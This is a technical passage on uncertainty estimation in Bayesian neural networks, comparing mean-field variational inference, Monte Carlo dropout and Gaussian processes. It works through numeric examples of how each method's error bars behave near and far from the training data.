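Mean-field inference treats the weights as independent, so the expected squared error at a training point is the squared error of the mean prediction plus σ₁²x² + σ₂²x², with no term that links the two weights. Each σ therefore solves the same equation as on the line, and 1/σ² = 668 for both. More generally, Margossian and Saul (2023) prove in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that for a Gaussian posterior, the mean-field mean is exact and the variance of each weight is one over its diagonal entry in the precision matrix. The off-diagonal entries of 667, which are there because the data constrain only the sum of the weights,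 do not affect these variances.

| | Standard deviation of each weight | At x = 1 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.71 | 0.039 | 1.42 |
| Mean-field | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.23 |

At x = 3, where there are no data, the mean-field variance is (9 + 25) / 668 = 0.051, so the standard deviation is 0.23, about a sixth of the correct value. At x = 1, where there are data, the variance is 2/668 = 0.003, so the standard deviation is 0.055, about 40% too large.

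The common view that variational methods underestimate uncertainty, which Blundell and colleagues repeat, holds for individual weights but not for every prediction. Margossian and Saul prove that mean-field inference never overstates the variance of a weight when the posterior is Gaussian. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that in linear regression with equal prior variances, the average mean-field variance at the training inputs is at least as large as the exact one. They also prove that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged over the principal directions of the posterior, is exactly 1. In the example, the ratio is 2.00 for the sum and 0.0015 for the difference.

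Real networks have the same problem because their weights also need to compensate for one another. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain this with two ReLU units and two clusters of data. Many curves pass through both clusters but bend at different places in the gap between them. Moving one bend spoils the fit at the second cluster unless other weights change to compensate, and they cannot do so when each weight is drawn independently. Mean-field training therefore produces either a poor fit or too little variation.

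They confirmed this with 50 tanh units and noisy points from a sine wave. The mean-field band was about as wide in the gap as at the data, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a narrow band at the data and a wider one in the gap. A Gaussian that kept all the correlations between weights also widened in the gap, so the independence assumption was at fault. (For some simple networks there are theorems that rule out a wider band in the gap, which belong with the shapes of error bars below.)

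### Why wide networks can ignore the data

The excess uncertainty at the data grows with the number of interchangeable weights. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, study a linear model with K such weights. Here, this means replacing the slope with (w₁ + … + w_K)/√K and giving each weight an N(0, 1) prior. The slope's prior standard deviation is 1 for every K, and the exact posterior over the line stays the same as in the original model. The mean-field posterior changes with K because the diagonal entries of the precision matrix fall to 1 + 667/K.

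| Number of weights K | Exact standard deviation at x = 1 | Mean-field standard deviation at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.97 |

With 10,000 weights, the band is almost as wide as before the data arrived, because the objective includes a separate penalty for moving each weight's distribution away from the prior. To match the exact band, every weight would need a variance of 1/668, which adds a penalty of 2.75 per weight, or about 27,500 in total. The fit term would improve by at most 333, the entire loss from leaving the slope's variance at 1, so the optimum stays near the prior. The exact posterior has to narrow only one direction, the sum of the weights, so it incurs the 2.75 penalty once.

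In these linear models only the band is wrong, but in a network the mean can be wrong too. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that under a standard prior, with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function such as tanh, the best mean-field posterior gives the same predictions as the prior in the limit of infinite width. The true posterior instead converges to that of a Gaussian process, which fits the data.

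Their proof has two main parts. The total charge that the optimum can pay is limited by how much better than the prior any network could fit the data, and this limit does not grow with width. But a network with M units per layer divides each layer's output by √M, so a fixed total charge buys less and less change in the function. For one hidden layer and one input, the mean prediction is at most

2(1 + |x|) · KL(q ‖ prior) / √M.

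With an odd activation function, a unit whose incoming weights have mean zero outputs zero on average. To move the mean prediction, training therefore has to shift the means of the weights both into and out of the unit, and both shifts increase the KL penalty.

The bound is far too loose for networks of ordinary size, as Coker and colleagues acknowledge. For 20 points on a line with a slope of 1 and noise of 0.1, a network would need roughly ten million units before the bound forced its prediction at x = 1 below the correct value of 1. In their experiments, the collapse occurred in much smaller networks. With two training points, at outputs of −1 and +1, networks with more than about 1,000 tanh units had a mean prediction within about 0.01 of zero for all inputs between −1 and 1.

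ReLU is not an odd function, and Coker and colleagues construct a data set on which a very wide ReLU network does not revert to the prior. But on the data sets they tested, ReLU networks also fit worse as width increased. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) likewise favors ReLU over the sigmoid, another S-shaped activation function, in wide mean-field networks. Odgers and colleagues saw a milder effect of width in two networks trained on points from a sine wave. Both mean predictions fit reasonably well, but the uncertainty band at the data was much wider with 512 units per layer than with 16.

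Blundell and colleagues' results on handwritten digits may be an early sign of the effect. With a Gaussian prior, the error rate rose from 1.82% to 2.04% as the layers grew from 400 to 1,200 units, compared with a rise from 1.83% to 1.88% in ordinary training. With a mixture of a broad and a narrow Gaussian as the prior, the error did not rise, so width was not the only factor.

In a wide mean-field network, a wide band at x = 3 may be a real response to missing data, or it may mean that the method has barely learned anything. In the second case, the band will also be wide at x = 0, so only a comparison with the band inside the training range can distinguish the two.

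### Giving the prior less weight

The common remedy is to multiply the penalty for moving away from the prior by a factor λ below 1. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, list published values of λ from 1/2 down to 0.00001. Scaling the penalty by λ is mathematically the same as counting each training point 1/λ times.

In the example with K interchangeable weights, λ = 1/K restores the exact band at the data. In the two-weight example, λ = 1/2 lowers the mean-field standard deviation at x = 1 from 0.055 to the correct 0.039, but it also lowers the standard deviation at x = 3 from 0.23 to 0.16, when it should have risen to 1.42. No single factor corrects both, because matching the exact value at x = 3 would require multiplying the mean-field variance by about 40, which would raise the standard deviation at x = 1 to 0.35, nine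 times too large.

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, tested multiplying the fit term by the ratio of weights to training points. For an image classifier with over a million weights and 1,000 training images, selecting by the ordinary objective gave a solution with 28.6% test accuracy, while selecting by the reweighted objective gave one with 87.3%.

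They also fitted a regression model with 1,024 fixed cosine features to 20 noisy points from sin(3x), using one shared spread for all the weights. The ordinary objective underfitted, with a wide band throughout. The reweighted one came closest to the true posterior near the data, but its band was too narrow far away. The squares of the features add up to about 1 at every input, so a single shared spread gives a band of nearly constant width, and reweighting can change that width but cannot make the band widen with distance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prior on the function has a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give a shared weight variance of 0.34 under the ordinary objective and 0.0099 under the reweighted one, so the band's standard deviation is about 0.58 and 0.10 respectively.

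Researchers disagree about why giving the data extra weight helps. Wenzel and colleagues used careful sampling instead of a mean-field family, and still found that classifiers predicted better from an artificially sharpened, or "cold", posterior. They took this as a sign that the prior, the likelihood or the inference was flawed. Izmailov and colleagues found that cold posteriors were unnecessary for near-optimal performance, and attributed most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the same images. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) suggests curation as the cause instead. If a data set keeps only examples on which several labellers agreed, each label is stronger evidence than the model assumes.

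Odgers and colleagues add that the mean-field approximation is enough to produce the effect, even when the prior and noise model are correct. On standard regression data sets, they found the scaling factor for the mean-field variance that best matched the exact predictions. It was below 1 for in-sample test points and always higher, often above 1, for out-of-sample points. Tuning λ on held-out points from the training range therefore tends to make the out-of-sample band worse.

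Keeping the correlations between weights would address the cause, but it takes a lot of computation. A network with 10,000 weights has about 50 million variances and covariances. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* estimates that for wider networks, variational inference with all of them would take at least a hundred times as long as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, even though speed is the reason for using variational inference. As a compromise, *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each layer's weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and puts independent distributions on their entries. Weights that share an entry then vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, factors of width 10 need tens of thousands of parameters, compared with two million for mean-field.

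### When the noise level is also uncertain

The examples so far treat the noise variance as known. *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (Monemi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) extends Bayes by Backprop by giving that variance its own distribution. The method computes the variance as the softplus of a single number S and learns a mean and a spread for S together with those of the weights, which adds two parameters to the network. The noise level is the same for all inputs, unlike in an output-distribution network, which predicts a variance for each input.

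They tested it on Blundell and colleagues' curve with the sine terms enlarged from 0.3 to 2. The 800 training inputs lay between −0.1 and 0.6, and the 200 test inputs between −0.25 and 0.85, so about a third of the test range was outside the training interval. Over ten repetitions, the new version had lower prediction errors and better coverage than the version with a fixed variance.

The gap was large on a genetic data set of 71 samples with 4,088 measurements each. After the researchers reduced the measurements to ten summary variables, the fixed-variance version's 95% intervals contained 80% of the test outcomes, while the new version's contained 98%. With all 4,088 measurements, the figures were 72% and 100%, and the new intervals were nearly three times as wide. Coverage of 100% suggests they were wider than necessary, although each repetition had only 15 test samples.

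Most of this gain probably comes from learning a better noise level, and little from being uncertain about it. With Gaussian noise and a well-fitted mean, 800 points determine the noise standard deviation to within about 2.5%, and 56 points, the size of the genetic training sets, to within about 9%. That uncertainty is too small to triple the width of an interval. In the fixed-variance version, the researchers set the noise from the training error of an ordinary network. This estimate is too low if that network overfits, though they imposed a minimum for the genetic data. A larger noise variance can also improve coverage beyond the training range, but it gives no information about which curves are still possible there.

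## What does Monte Carlo dropout measure?

Unlike Bayes by Backprop, which doubles the number of parameters to train, Monte Carlo dropout adds none. It works on an existing network if that network was trained with dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network cannot rely heavily on any one of them. It was already commonly used to reduce overfitting when researchers began using it to estimate uncertainty.

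### The procedure

The method has four steps, where p is the probability of switching a unit off:

1. For every training example, draw a random mask. The mask sets each unit's output to zero with probability p and otherwise divides it by 1 − p, which leaves the average output unchanged.
2. Compute the loss with that mask in place and change the weights to lower it. The loss usually includes weight decay, a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.
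3. To predict at a new input, keep drawing masks, and run the network T times with a different mask each time.
4. Report the mean of the T outputs as the prediction. For the variance, add the noise variance, 1/τ, to the variance of the outputs.

Suppose five passes at x = 3 give 2.8, 3.1, 3.3, 2.9 and 2.9. Their mean is 3.0 and their variance is 0.032. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variance is 0.042 and the total standard deviation is 0.20. Ordinary dropout predicts once with every unit on, so it gives no spread.

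In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 25% with 10 passes and about 2% with 1,000.

Published plots of individual dropout curves can look very different, even for the same network, depending on how the dropout masks are sampled. Gal points out that sampling a new mask at every input produces a jagged line, because each point comes from a different function. Using one mask for the whole range gives a smooth curve, which is a proper draw from the distribution over functions. The mean and variance at each input are the same either way.

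When a network has a single input, researchers usually don't apply dropout to it, because dropping it removes x from the calculation and the network then returns the same value for every x. For example, if a network computes f(x) = x and drops its input with probability 0.1, then at x = 3 it outputs 0 in a tenth of the passes and 3.33 (3/0.9) in the rest. The standard deviation is 1.0, however many hidden units the network has. In *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of the same thesis, half of the sampled functions were flat at zero when the input had a dropout probability of 0.5. Setting that probability to zero fixes the first-layer weights, so the uncertainty comes only from the later layers.

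### The variational reading

Gal and Ghahramani's central claim is that a network trained this way has already performed approximate variational inference. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all the weights that leave it to zero. The family of distributions therefore has two points for each unit: its outgoing weights all take their trained values with probability 1 − p, or they are all zero with probability p. (Here the masks are plain zeros and ones, without the division by 1 − p.)

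One random mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of the fit term in the variational objective. For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1/l on each weight, the penalty for moving away from the prior is approximately (1 − p)l²/2 times the sum of the squared trained weights, plus a constant. Dividing everything by τN, where N is the number of training points, gives

loss = average of ½(y − prediction)² + (1 − p)l² / (2τN) × sum of squared weights.

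This is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay. Matching the two penalties gives the noise precision that a given weight decay implies:

τ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nλ).

Gal and Ghahramani derive this for a deep Gaussian process, which feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next. In an appendix (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), they add that the same calculation can describe a Bayesian neural network.

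The formula for τ includes the number of training points, N, so the weight decay has to change when N does. For 20 training points, l = 1, p = 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, τ is 100 and the weight decay should be 0.000225. If someone collects 2,000 points and keeps the same weight decay, the formula gives τ = 1, which implies a noise standard deviation of 1.0 even though the measurements are no noisier. In their benchmark tests, Gal and Ghahramani avoided this by choosing τ on validation data and computing the weight decay from it.

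Dropout had a better average log-likelihood than two other approximate Bayesian methods on all ten standard data sets in those tests. However, the test points came from random splits of the same data, so the tests provide little evidence about predictions at inputs far from the training data.

In the derivation, the KL divergence between a distribution on isolated points and a smooth Gaussian prior is infinite, so Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian of fixed standard deviation, perhaps 10⁻³³. In mean-field inference, the KL penalty for a small σ keeps each weight uncertain. Here the penalty is about 75 per weight, but it has no effect on training because it is constant. Ordinary dropout training adjusts only the weights' values and has no separate parameter for their uncertainty.

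In *Deep Insights*, another chapter of the thesis, Gal notes that the bound on the model's evidence loosens as the Gaussians narrow, and diverges when their width reaches zero. The chapter proposes a prior over only the numbers a computer can represent, which removes the diverging term without changing the training loss.

### The variance with one hidden layer

For a network with one hidden layer, the dropout variance has an exact formula. Write the output as a sum of contributions,

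f(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + c_K(x),

where c_k(x) is the output of unit k times its outgoing weight. A mask multiplies each contribution by a random number z, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The mean of z is 1. The mean of z² is (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(1 − p), so the variance of z is 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p). The units switch off independently, so their variances add:

dropout variance at x = p/(1 − p) × (c₁(x)² + c₂(x)² + … + c_K(x)²).

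Suppose K equal ReLU units together give f(x) = x for positive x, each contributing x/K. The squares of these contributions sum to x²/K. With a dropout rate of p = 0.1, the factor p/(1 − p) is 1/9, so the variance is x²/(9K), which equals 1/K at x = 3.

| Units K | Dropout probability p | Standard deviation at x = 1 | Standard deviation at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
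| 100 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.010 |

All four networks make the same prediction with every unit on, but their error bars at x = 3 differ by a factor of 100 because of two settings the designer chose.

For given weights, the formula contains neither the number of training points nor their positions. The band is three times wider at x = 3 than at x = 1 because the units' outputs are three times larger there. Suppose the training inputs had come from between 2 and 4, and training had ended with the same weights. With one unit, the standard deviation would still be 1.0 at x = 3, in the middle of the data. For negative x the units are silent, so the standard deviation there is zero, with no data anywhere near. (For ReLU units the variance is also convex in x, which restricts what the band can do in a gap.)

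The formula also depends on the mask only through its mean and variance, so multiplying each unit by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p) would give the same band. In *Uncertainty Quality*, dropout and Gaussian noise of this kind produced practically identical uncertainty in networks with four hidden layers, so the agreement seems to extend beyond the one-layer case. In a one-layer network, the spread measures how much the output changes when random noise disturbs the units. It is larger when a few units contribute a lot than when many units each contribute a little.

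Training does influence the spread, because it determines the contributions. Averaged over masks, the squared error at a training point is

(y − f(x))² + dropout variance at x,

so the loss penalises the spread at every training input. For a fixed sum, the squares add up to the least when all the contributions are equal, which is why the example used equal units. With a single unit, the best slope is 0.9 instead of 1, because a smaller contribution also reduces the penalty. With 100 units it is 0.999. As with the variance output of an output-distribution network, the loss has no term at x = 3.

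This penalty can reduce the spread only so far. If the output layer adds no constant of its own, the standard deviation with K units is at least

|f(x)| × √(p / ((1 − p)K)).

At x = 3, with 100 units and p = 0.1, that minimum is 0.10. A network that correctly predicts 3 there cannot have a narrower band, even if a million training points at x = 3 all match its prediction.

### The objection about the amount of data

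Ian Osband pointed out in a 2016 workshop note that uncertainty about the function should shrink as data accumulate, but the dropout spread need not. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) state this as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With p fixed, copying every point in the training set several times leaves the average loss unchanged for any setting of the weights, so the best weights stay the same, and so does the dropout distribution.

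They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", since nobody collects exact copies of their data. But it matters when a learning agent uses dropout uncertainty to decide what to explore, because the agent cannot distinguish evidence it has seen once from the same evidence seen a thousand times.

Defenders of dropout reply that one can tune p, make the weight decay depend on N, or learn p during training. We can test all three on the line from the previous section. Its slope is again (w₁ + … + w_K)/√K with K = 100, and every weight has its own mask. The noise and the prior are the same as before, and the outcomes lie on a line with slope 1. The table gives the standard deviation of the prediction at x = 3, excluding observation noise. The last two columns come from minimising the objective in *Deep Insights*, adapted to this noise level.

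| Training points | Exact posterior | Dropout with p = 0.1 | Learned p | Dropout with learned p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.116 | 0.0997 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.0116 | 0.0999 | 0.03 | 0.051 |
| 200,000 | 0.00116 | 0.0999 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | effectively 0 |

The results in the p = 0.1 column already include the variational formula's weight decay, which shrinks as 1/N. The lemma therefore does not strictly apply, since copying the data now changes the loss. But the weaker penalty lets the weights grow slightly, so the dropout band widens with more data, from 0.0997 to 0.0999, while the exact band becomes a hundred times narrower over the same rows.

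In principle, someone could follow the exact posterior by retuning p for each data set, which in the example means lowering it from 0.13 at 20 points to 0.0015 at 2,000. These values are hard to find because held-out outcomes include noise, so scoring against them tests the total variance. With 2,000 points, the exact model variance at x = 1 is 0.000015 and the noise variance is 0.01. Held-out points from the training range therefore contain almost no information about the model variance, which determines the band at x = 3.

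Tuning p can also compensate for a wrong noise level. In *Deep Insights*, Gal trained networks with four hidden layers on 5,000 synthetic points, trying several values of p. With τ at 50, which implies a noise standard deviation of 0.14, the band from the network without dropout was too narrow to cover the scatter in the data. Raising p widened the band and improved the test likelihood, until the network began to underfit at p = 0.75. *Uncertainty Quality* reports that the true precision for this data set was 10, which implies a noise standard deviation of 0.32. With τ at that value, the network without dropout had a better test likelihood than the one with p = 0.5. The dropout spread at τ = 50 was therefore probably compensating for data uncertainty missing from the model.

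At τ = 10, the variational bound was still better with p = 0.5 than with no dropout, so choosing p by the bound would have made the predictions worse. With a thousand times as much data, the bound and the test likelihood agreed again. One of Gal's explanations is that the prior dominates the objective when the dataset is small relative to the network.

In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall train the dropout probability p along with the model's weights, because a grid search takes too much computation for large models and is impossible for an agent that learns continually. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful derivative with respect to p, so they replace it with a smooth approximation whose values lie between 0 and 1, mostly close to the two ends. They also add a term to the objective that favours high mask entropy, which pushes p towards 0.5. This effect is strongest in wide layers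 and weakens as the amount of data grows.

Dropout can respond to the amount of data when p is learned. For linear regression, *Deep Insights* contains a proof that the best p goes to zero as N grows, so the spread vanishes as it should. The table shows that the spread can still shrink at a badly wrong rate. The learned band is more than twice as wide as the exact one at 20 points and more than four times as wide at 2,000. By 200,000 points its width is almost zero, although the exact standard deviation is still 0.00116.

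The learned dropout rate p falls much faster with data than the exact variance does because of the shape of the approximating family. The data give the slope a precision A, which is 667 for 20 points. Switching off one of K equal weights removes about 1/K of the slope, which raises the loss by about A/(2K²). Once that increase is large, p is roughly exp(−A/(2K²)), so it falls exponentially with the amount of data, while the exact variance falls only as 1/A. With a single weight, p is about 10⁻¹⁴⁴ at 20 points. Osband and colleagues make the same reservation about Concrete Dropout in general terms, noting that its approximation improves with data but has no guarantee on the rate or the remaining error.

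*Deep Insights* reports a similar result for real networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The networks learned p from between 10 and 10,000 points on the line y = 2x + 8, with noise of 1. As the data set grew, the learned p fell from about 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.2 in every layer except the first. In the first layer, where dropout would remove the only input, p stayed near zero at every size.

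The model uncertainty also fell, but the plot's vertical scale runs only from 0.6 to 1.1, so it can't have fallen by much more than half. If we knew the function was a straight line, the standard deviation would fall by a factor of about 32, from roughly 0.45 to 0.014. A network can also fit curves, so it should be less certain than that, but 10,000 points with noise of 1 still determine a nearly straight curve to within much less than 0.6 over most of the range.

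### Sensitivity to settings

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) warn in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* that the quality of the uncertainty estimates varies with the architecture and training procedure, so users have to test these choices carefully. One reason is that, in the one-layer formula, width and dropout probability change the uncertainty band without changing the prediction.

The evidence from deeper networks is less consistent. Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks with p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The networks' uncertainty differed early in training but was almost indistinguishable by the end, and they suggest that both had converged to the uncertainty of the underlying Gaussian process. In a one-layer network with the same weights, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 would have widened the band by 50%. *Deep Insights* reports that a smaller p reduces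 the uncertainty for a fixed model size, which agrees with the formula.

The same chapter recommends large models because they give larger uncertainty far from the data. In the one-layer example, however, adding width at a fixed p reduces the uncertainty. Large models also need a larger p, which may explain part of the difference, but even with p = 0.5, 10,000 equal units give a standard deviation of only 0.03 at x = 3. Depth probably matters too, because random changes in one layer alter the inputs to the next, an effect the one-layer formula doesn't include.

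### Is it Bayesian?

The variational interpretation shows that dropout training approximately minimises a recognised objective over a particular family of distributions, but that family may contain nothing close to the posterior. For example, when a model with one weight is fitted to 20 points, dropout with p = 0.1 gives the line a slope of 0 with probability 0.1 and 0.9985 with probability 0.9, so the true slope of 1 has probability zero. The exact posterior is a single smooth peak around 0.9985 with a standard deviation of 0.039.

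*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc et al., 2021) found that the dropout posterior assigned zero probability to the true model on test problems with exact solutions. Gal and Ghahramani had noted that the dropout distribution has many separate peaks, which Le Folgoc and colleagues attribute to the design of the masks because the true predictive distribution does not have them. In the example, predictions at x = 3 fall at either 0 or 3.0, although nothing in the data makes 0 plausible.

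They also argue that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating inference in the original one. Gal had considered something similar when the bound and the test likelihood disagreed. One explanation in *Deep Insights* is that p may be part of the model, not the approximation. This would be true if the prior set some weights to exactly zero, because changing p would then change the prior. Such a model could justify a spread that looks strange under a Gaussian prior, but the user would have to believe that whole units are absent with some probability.

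In the appendix to their original derivation, Gal and Ghahramani say that the dropout model is not calibrated, and suggest comparing each standard deviation with others from the same network instead of relying on its absolute size. A value of 5 suggests high uncertainty if nearly all other inputs have values between 0.2 and 2, but low uncertainty if most have values between 10 and 15. This comparison removes arbitrary differences in scale, including those from p and K in the one-layer example, but it cannot correct the order in which inputs are ranked. If all the units in that example output zero for negative x, the standard deviation at x = −3 is zero, and that input ranks as more certain than any positive training input.

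## Why do error bars widen with distance in some networks and level off in others?

In the one-layer dropout example, the band is three times wider at x = 3 than at x = 1 because the ReLU outputs are three times larger there. The activation function similarly affects methods that do respond to the data, including exact Bayesian inference.

### Straight lines and plateaus

Beyond its last kink, a ReLU network is a straight line, f(x) = a + bx. If the weights are uncertain, then so are a and b, and

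variance at x = Var(a) + 2x · Cov(a, b) + x² · Var(b).

Far from the data the last term dominates, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to distance.

A tanh unit approaches 1 or −1 instead. Every function drawn from a one-layer tanh network therefore ends in a plateau, and the standard deviation approaches the spread of the plateau heights. Suppose a single unit has an outgoing weight with a standard deviation of 0.5 and receives x as its sum. The standard deviation of its contribution is:

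| Activation | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Tanh | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The plateau can start far from the data, because a tanh unit with an incoming weight of 0.01 is still almost linear at x = 30.

Growth in proportion to distance is slower than it may sound, because the mean of a ReLU network also grows linearly. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, show what this does to a classifier with two classes. To a good approximation, its confidence is the logistic function of

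mean / √(1 + π · variance / 8).

If the slope has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean far out is 2x and the variance is x². The confidence then approaches 0.96 as x grows. Without weight uncertainty, it would approach 1. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), proved that the limit is below 1 and that the covariance of the weights controls it.

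Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the slow growth to the limited number of kinks. Suppose ReLU units have kinks spread evenly along the x-axis, with independent outgoing weights whose variances add up to 1 per unit of length. A unit with its kink at c contributes (x − c)² to the variance once x is past c. If the kinks fill only the training range, from −1 to 1, the total variance is 2x² + 2/3. If they continue indefinitely to the right, it is (x + 1)³/3. The two variances are similar at x = 3 (18.7 and 21.3) but not at x = 30 (1,801 and 9,930).

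The paper's remedy is to add a Gaussian process with this cubic growth to a trained network. Its variance is negligible near the origin, where the data are, so predictions there hardly change. Far from the data, confidence falls to that of a random guess.

### One formula for the three cases

For a Gaussian process with kernel k and noise variance σ², the variance of the function at x after seeing the data is

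k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

Here kₓ contains the covariances between the value at x and the values at the training inputs, K contains the covariances among the values at the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The formula does not include the observed outcomes, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the width of the band depends only on where the training inputs are.

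The formula also applies to very wide networks. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use the fact that a Bayesian network with suitably scaled priors converges to a Gaussian process as its layers widen. The kernel of that process depends on the activation function. Tanh has no known closed-form kernel, but the error function does, and it has a similar S-shaped curve.

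The table applies the formula to two training points, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The network kernels are for one hidden layer with standard Gaussian priors, scaled for width. The squared-exponential kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), with a length scale of 1. The standard deviations in the table exclude observation noise.

| Kernel | x = 0, in the gap | x = 1, at a point | x = 3 | x = 30 | Limit far away |
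|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 0.29 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 15.0 | none |
| Error-function network | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Squared-exponential | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the ReLU network, the prior variance is 1.5 + x²/2, which is 6 at x = 3 and 451.5 at x = 30. The two points remove about half of it at x = 30, and what remains still grows with the square of the distance. (This network has infinitely many units, but its variance is not cubic, because too few of its kinks lie far out.)

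The prior variance of the error-function network never exceeds 2. The network's outputs on its plateaus also stay correlated with its outputs at the two data points, so those points remove 1.40 of that variance even at unlimited distance. The error bars therefore level off at a standard deviation of 0.77, compared with 1.41 under the prior.

With the squared-exponential kernel, the prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the covariance with the data vanishes far from the data. At x = 3 the covariance with the nearer point is 0.135, so the data reduce the variance by less than 2%. How quickly this happens depends on the length scale. With a length scale of 5, the standard deviation at x = 3 would be 0.27, but it would still rise to 1 further out.

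The ReLU and squared-exponential bands are almost the same width at x = 3, but at x = 30 the ReLU band is fifteen times wider.

### The carbon dioxide test

*Uncertainty Quality* shows the same contrast with dropout on real data. Gal trained networks on the earlier part of a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used them to extrapolate the curve. The data has about 200 points and almost no noise, and the networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units.

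None of the models continued the seasonal cycle. At an input far beyond the data, ordinary dropout without repeated passes gave an unreasonable value and no sign of uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, the ReLU network's mean was also wrong, but its band kept widening with distance. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel also grew away from the data. The tanh network's Monte Carlo dropout band stayed bounded, and Gal drew it at eight standard deviations, rather than the two used for the other models, to make it visible.

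A second experiment varied the activation function and the inference method independently. On the 5,000 synthetic points from the earlier dropout tests, Gal compared dropout, Gaussian noise on the units, independent Gaussians over the weights, and a mixture of two Gaussians. The results are plots without scores. They show the band widening far from the data under all four methods with ReLU units, but under none of them with tanh or sigmoid units.

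### Two theorems about one hidden layer

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the approximating families used in dropout and mean-field inference restrict the shape of the error band. The proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units.

With dropout on the hidden units but not the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The proof for one input starts from the one-layer formula, where the variance is a positive constant times the sum of the squared contributions.

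1. The contribution of a unit is w · max(0, ux + v), where u and v are its incoming weight and constant and w is its outgoing weight.
2. The square of this is zero on one side of the kink and the parabola w²(ux + v)² on the other. The parabola starts with a slope of zero at the kink, so the slope of the whole curve never decreases as x increases.
3. A curve whose slope never decreases is convex, and a sum of convex curves is convex.

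The proof needs the square of the activation function to be convex. The square of tanh levels off, so the theorem does not apply to tanh networks. The proof also needs the outgoing weights to vary independently, because correlations would add terms that can be negative.

Because the variance is convex, once it starts to rise outside the data, it cannot fall or rise more slowly farther out. If it is 0.01 at x = 0 and 0.04 at x = 1, it must be at least 0.10 at x = 3. This is true wherever the training points were, so a widening band is weak evidence that dropout is responding to missing data. In a gap between two clusters, the variance cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two ends.

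Mean-field inference also makes the incoming weights random, and the theorem is then weaker. For an input p below zero, an input q above zero, and any r that is no further from zero than either of them,

variance at r ≤ variance at p + variance at q.

The law of total variance splits the variance into two parts. The first is the variance due to the outgoing weights, averaged over the incoming weights, and it is convex because it is an average of convex functions. The second comes from the incoming weights and is a weighted sum of the variances of the units' outputs, which need not be convex. If a unit's incoming weight has a positive mean, the variance of its output rises with x above zero and is at least as large at x as at −x, so its value at r is no more than its value at q. If the mean is negative, its value at r is no more than its value at p. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

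In the two-point example, a dropout band with a standard deviation of 0.10 at both points can have a standard deviation of at most 0.10 at x = 0. A mean-field band can reach 0.14, which is still less than half the exact 0.29. Better optimisation or a different prior cannot raise these limits, because they hold for every member of each family. Outside the data, the mean-field bound also means that if the variance is 1 at x = 3, the variances at −10 and 10 must add up to at least 1, so the band cannot shrink to zero at both points.

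With several inputs, the mean-field bound holds only along certain lines, such as those through the origin. Foong and colleagues placed pairs of clusters at random in five dimensions and found that both approximations still failed to show the extra uncertainty between the clusters.

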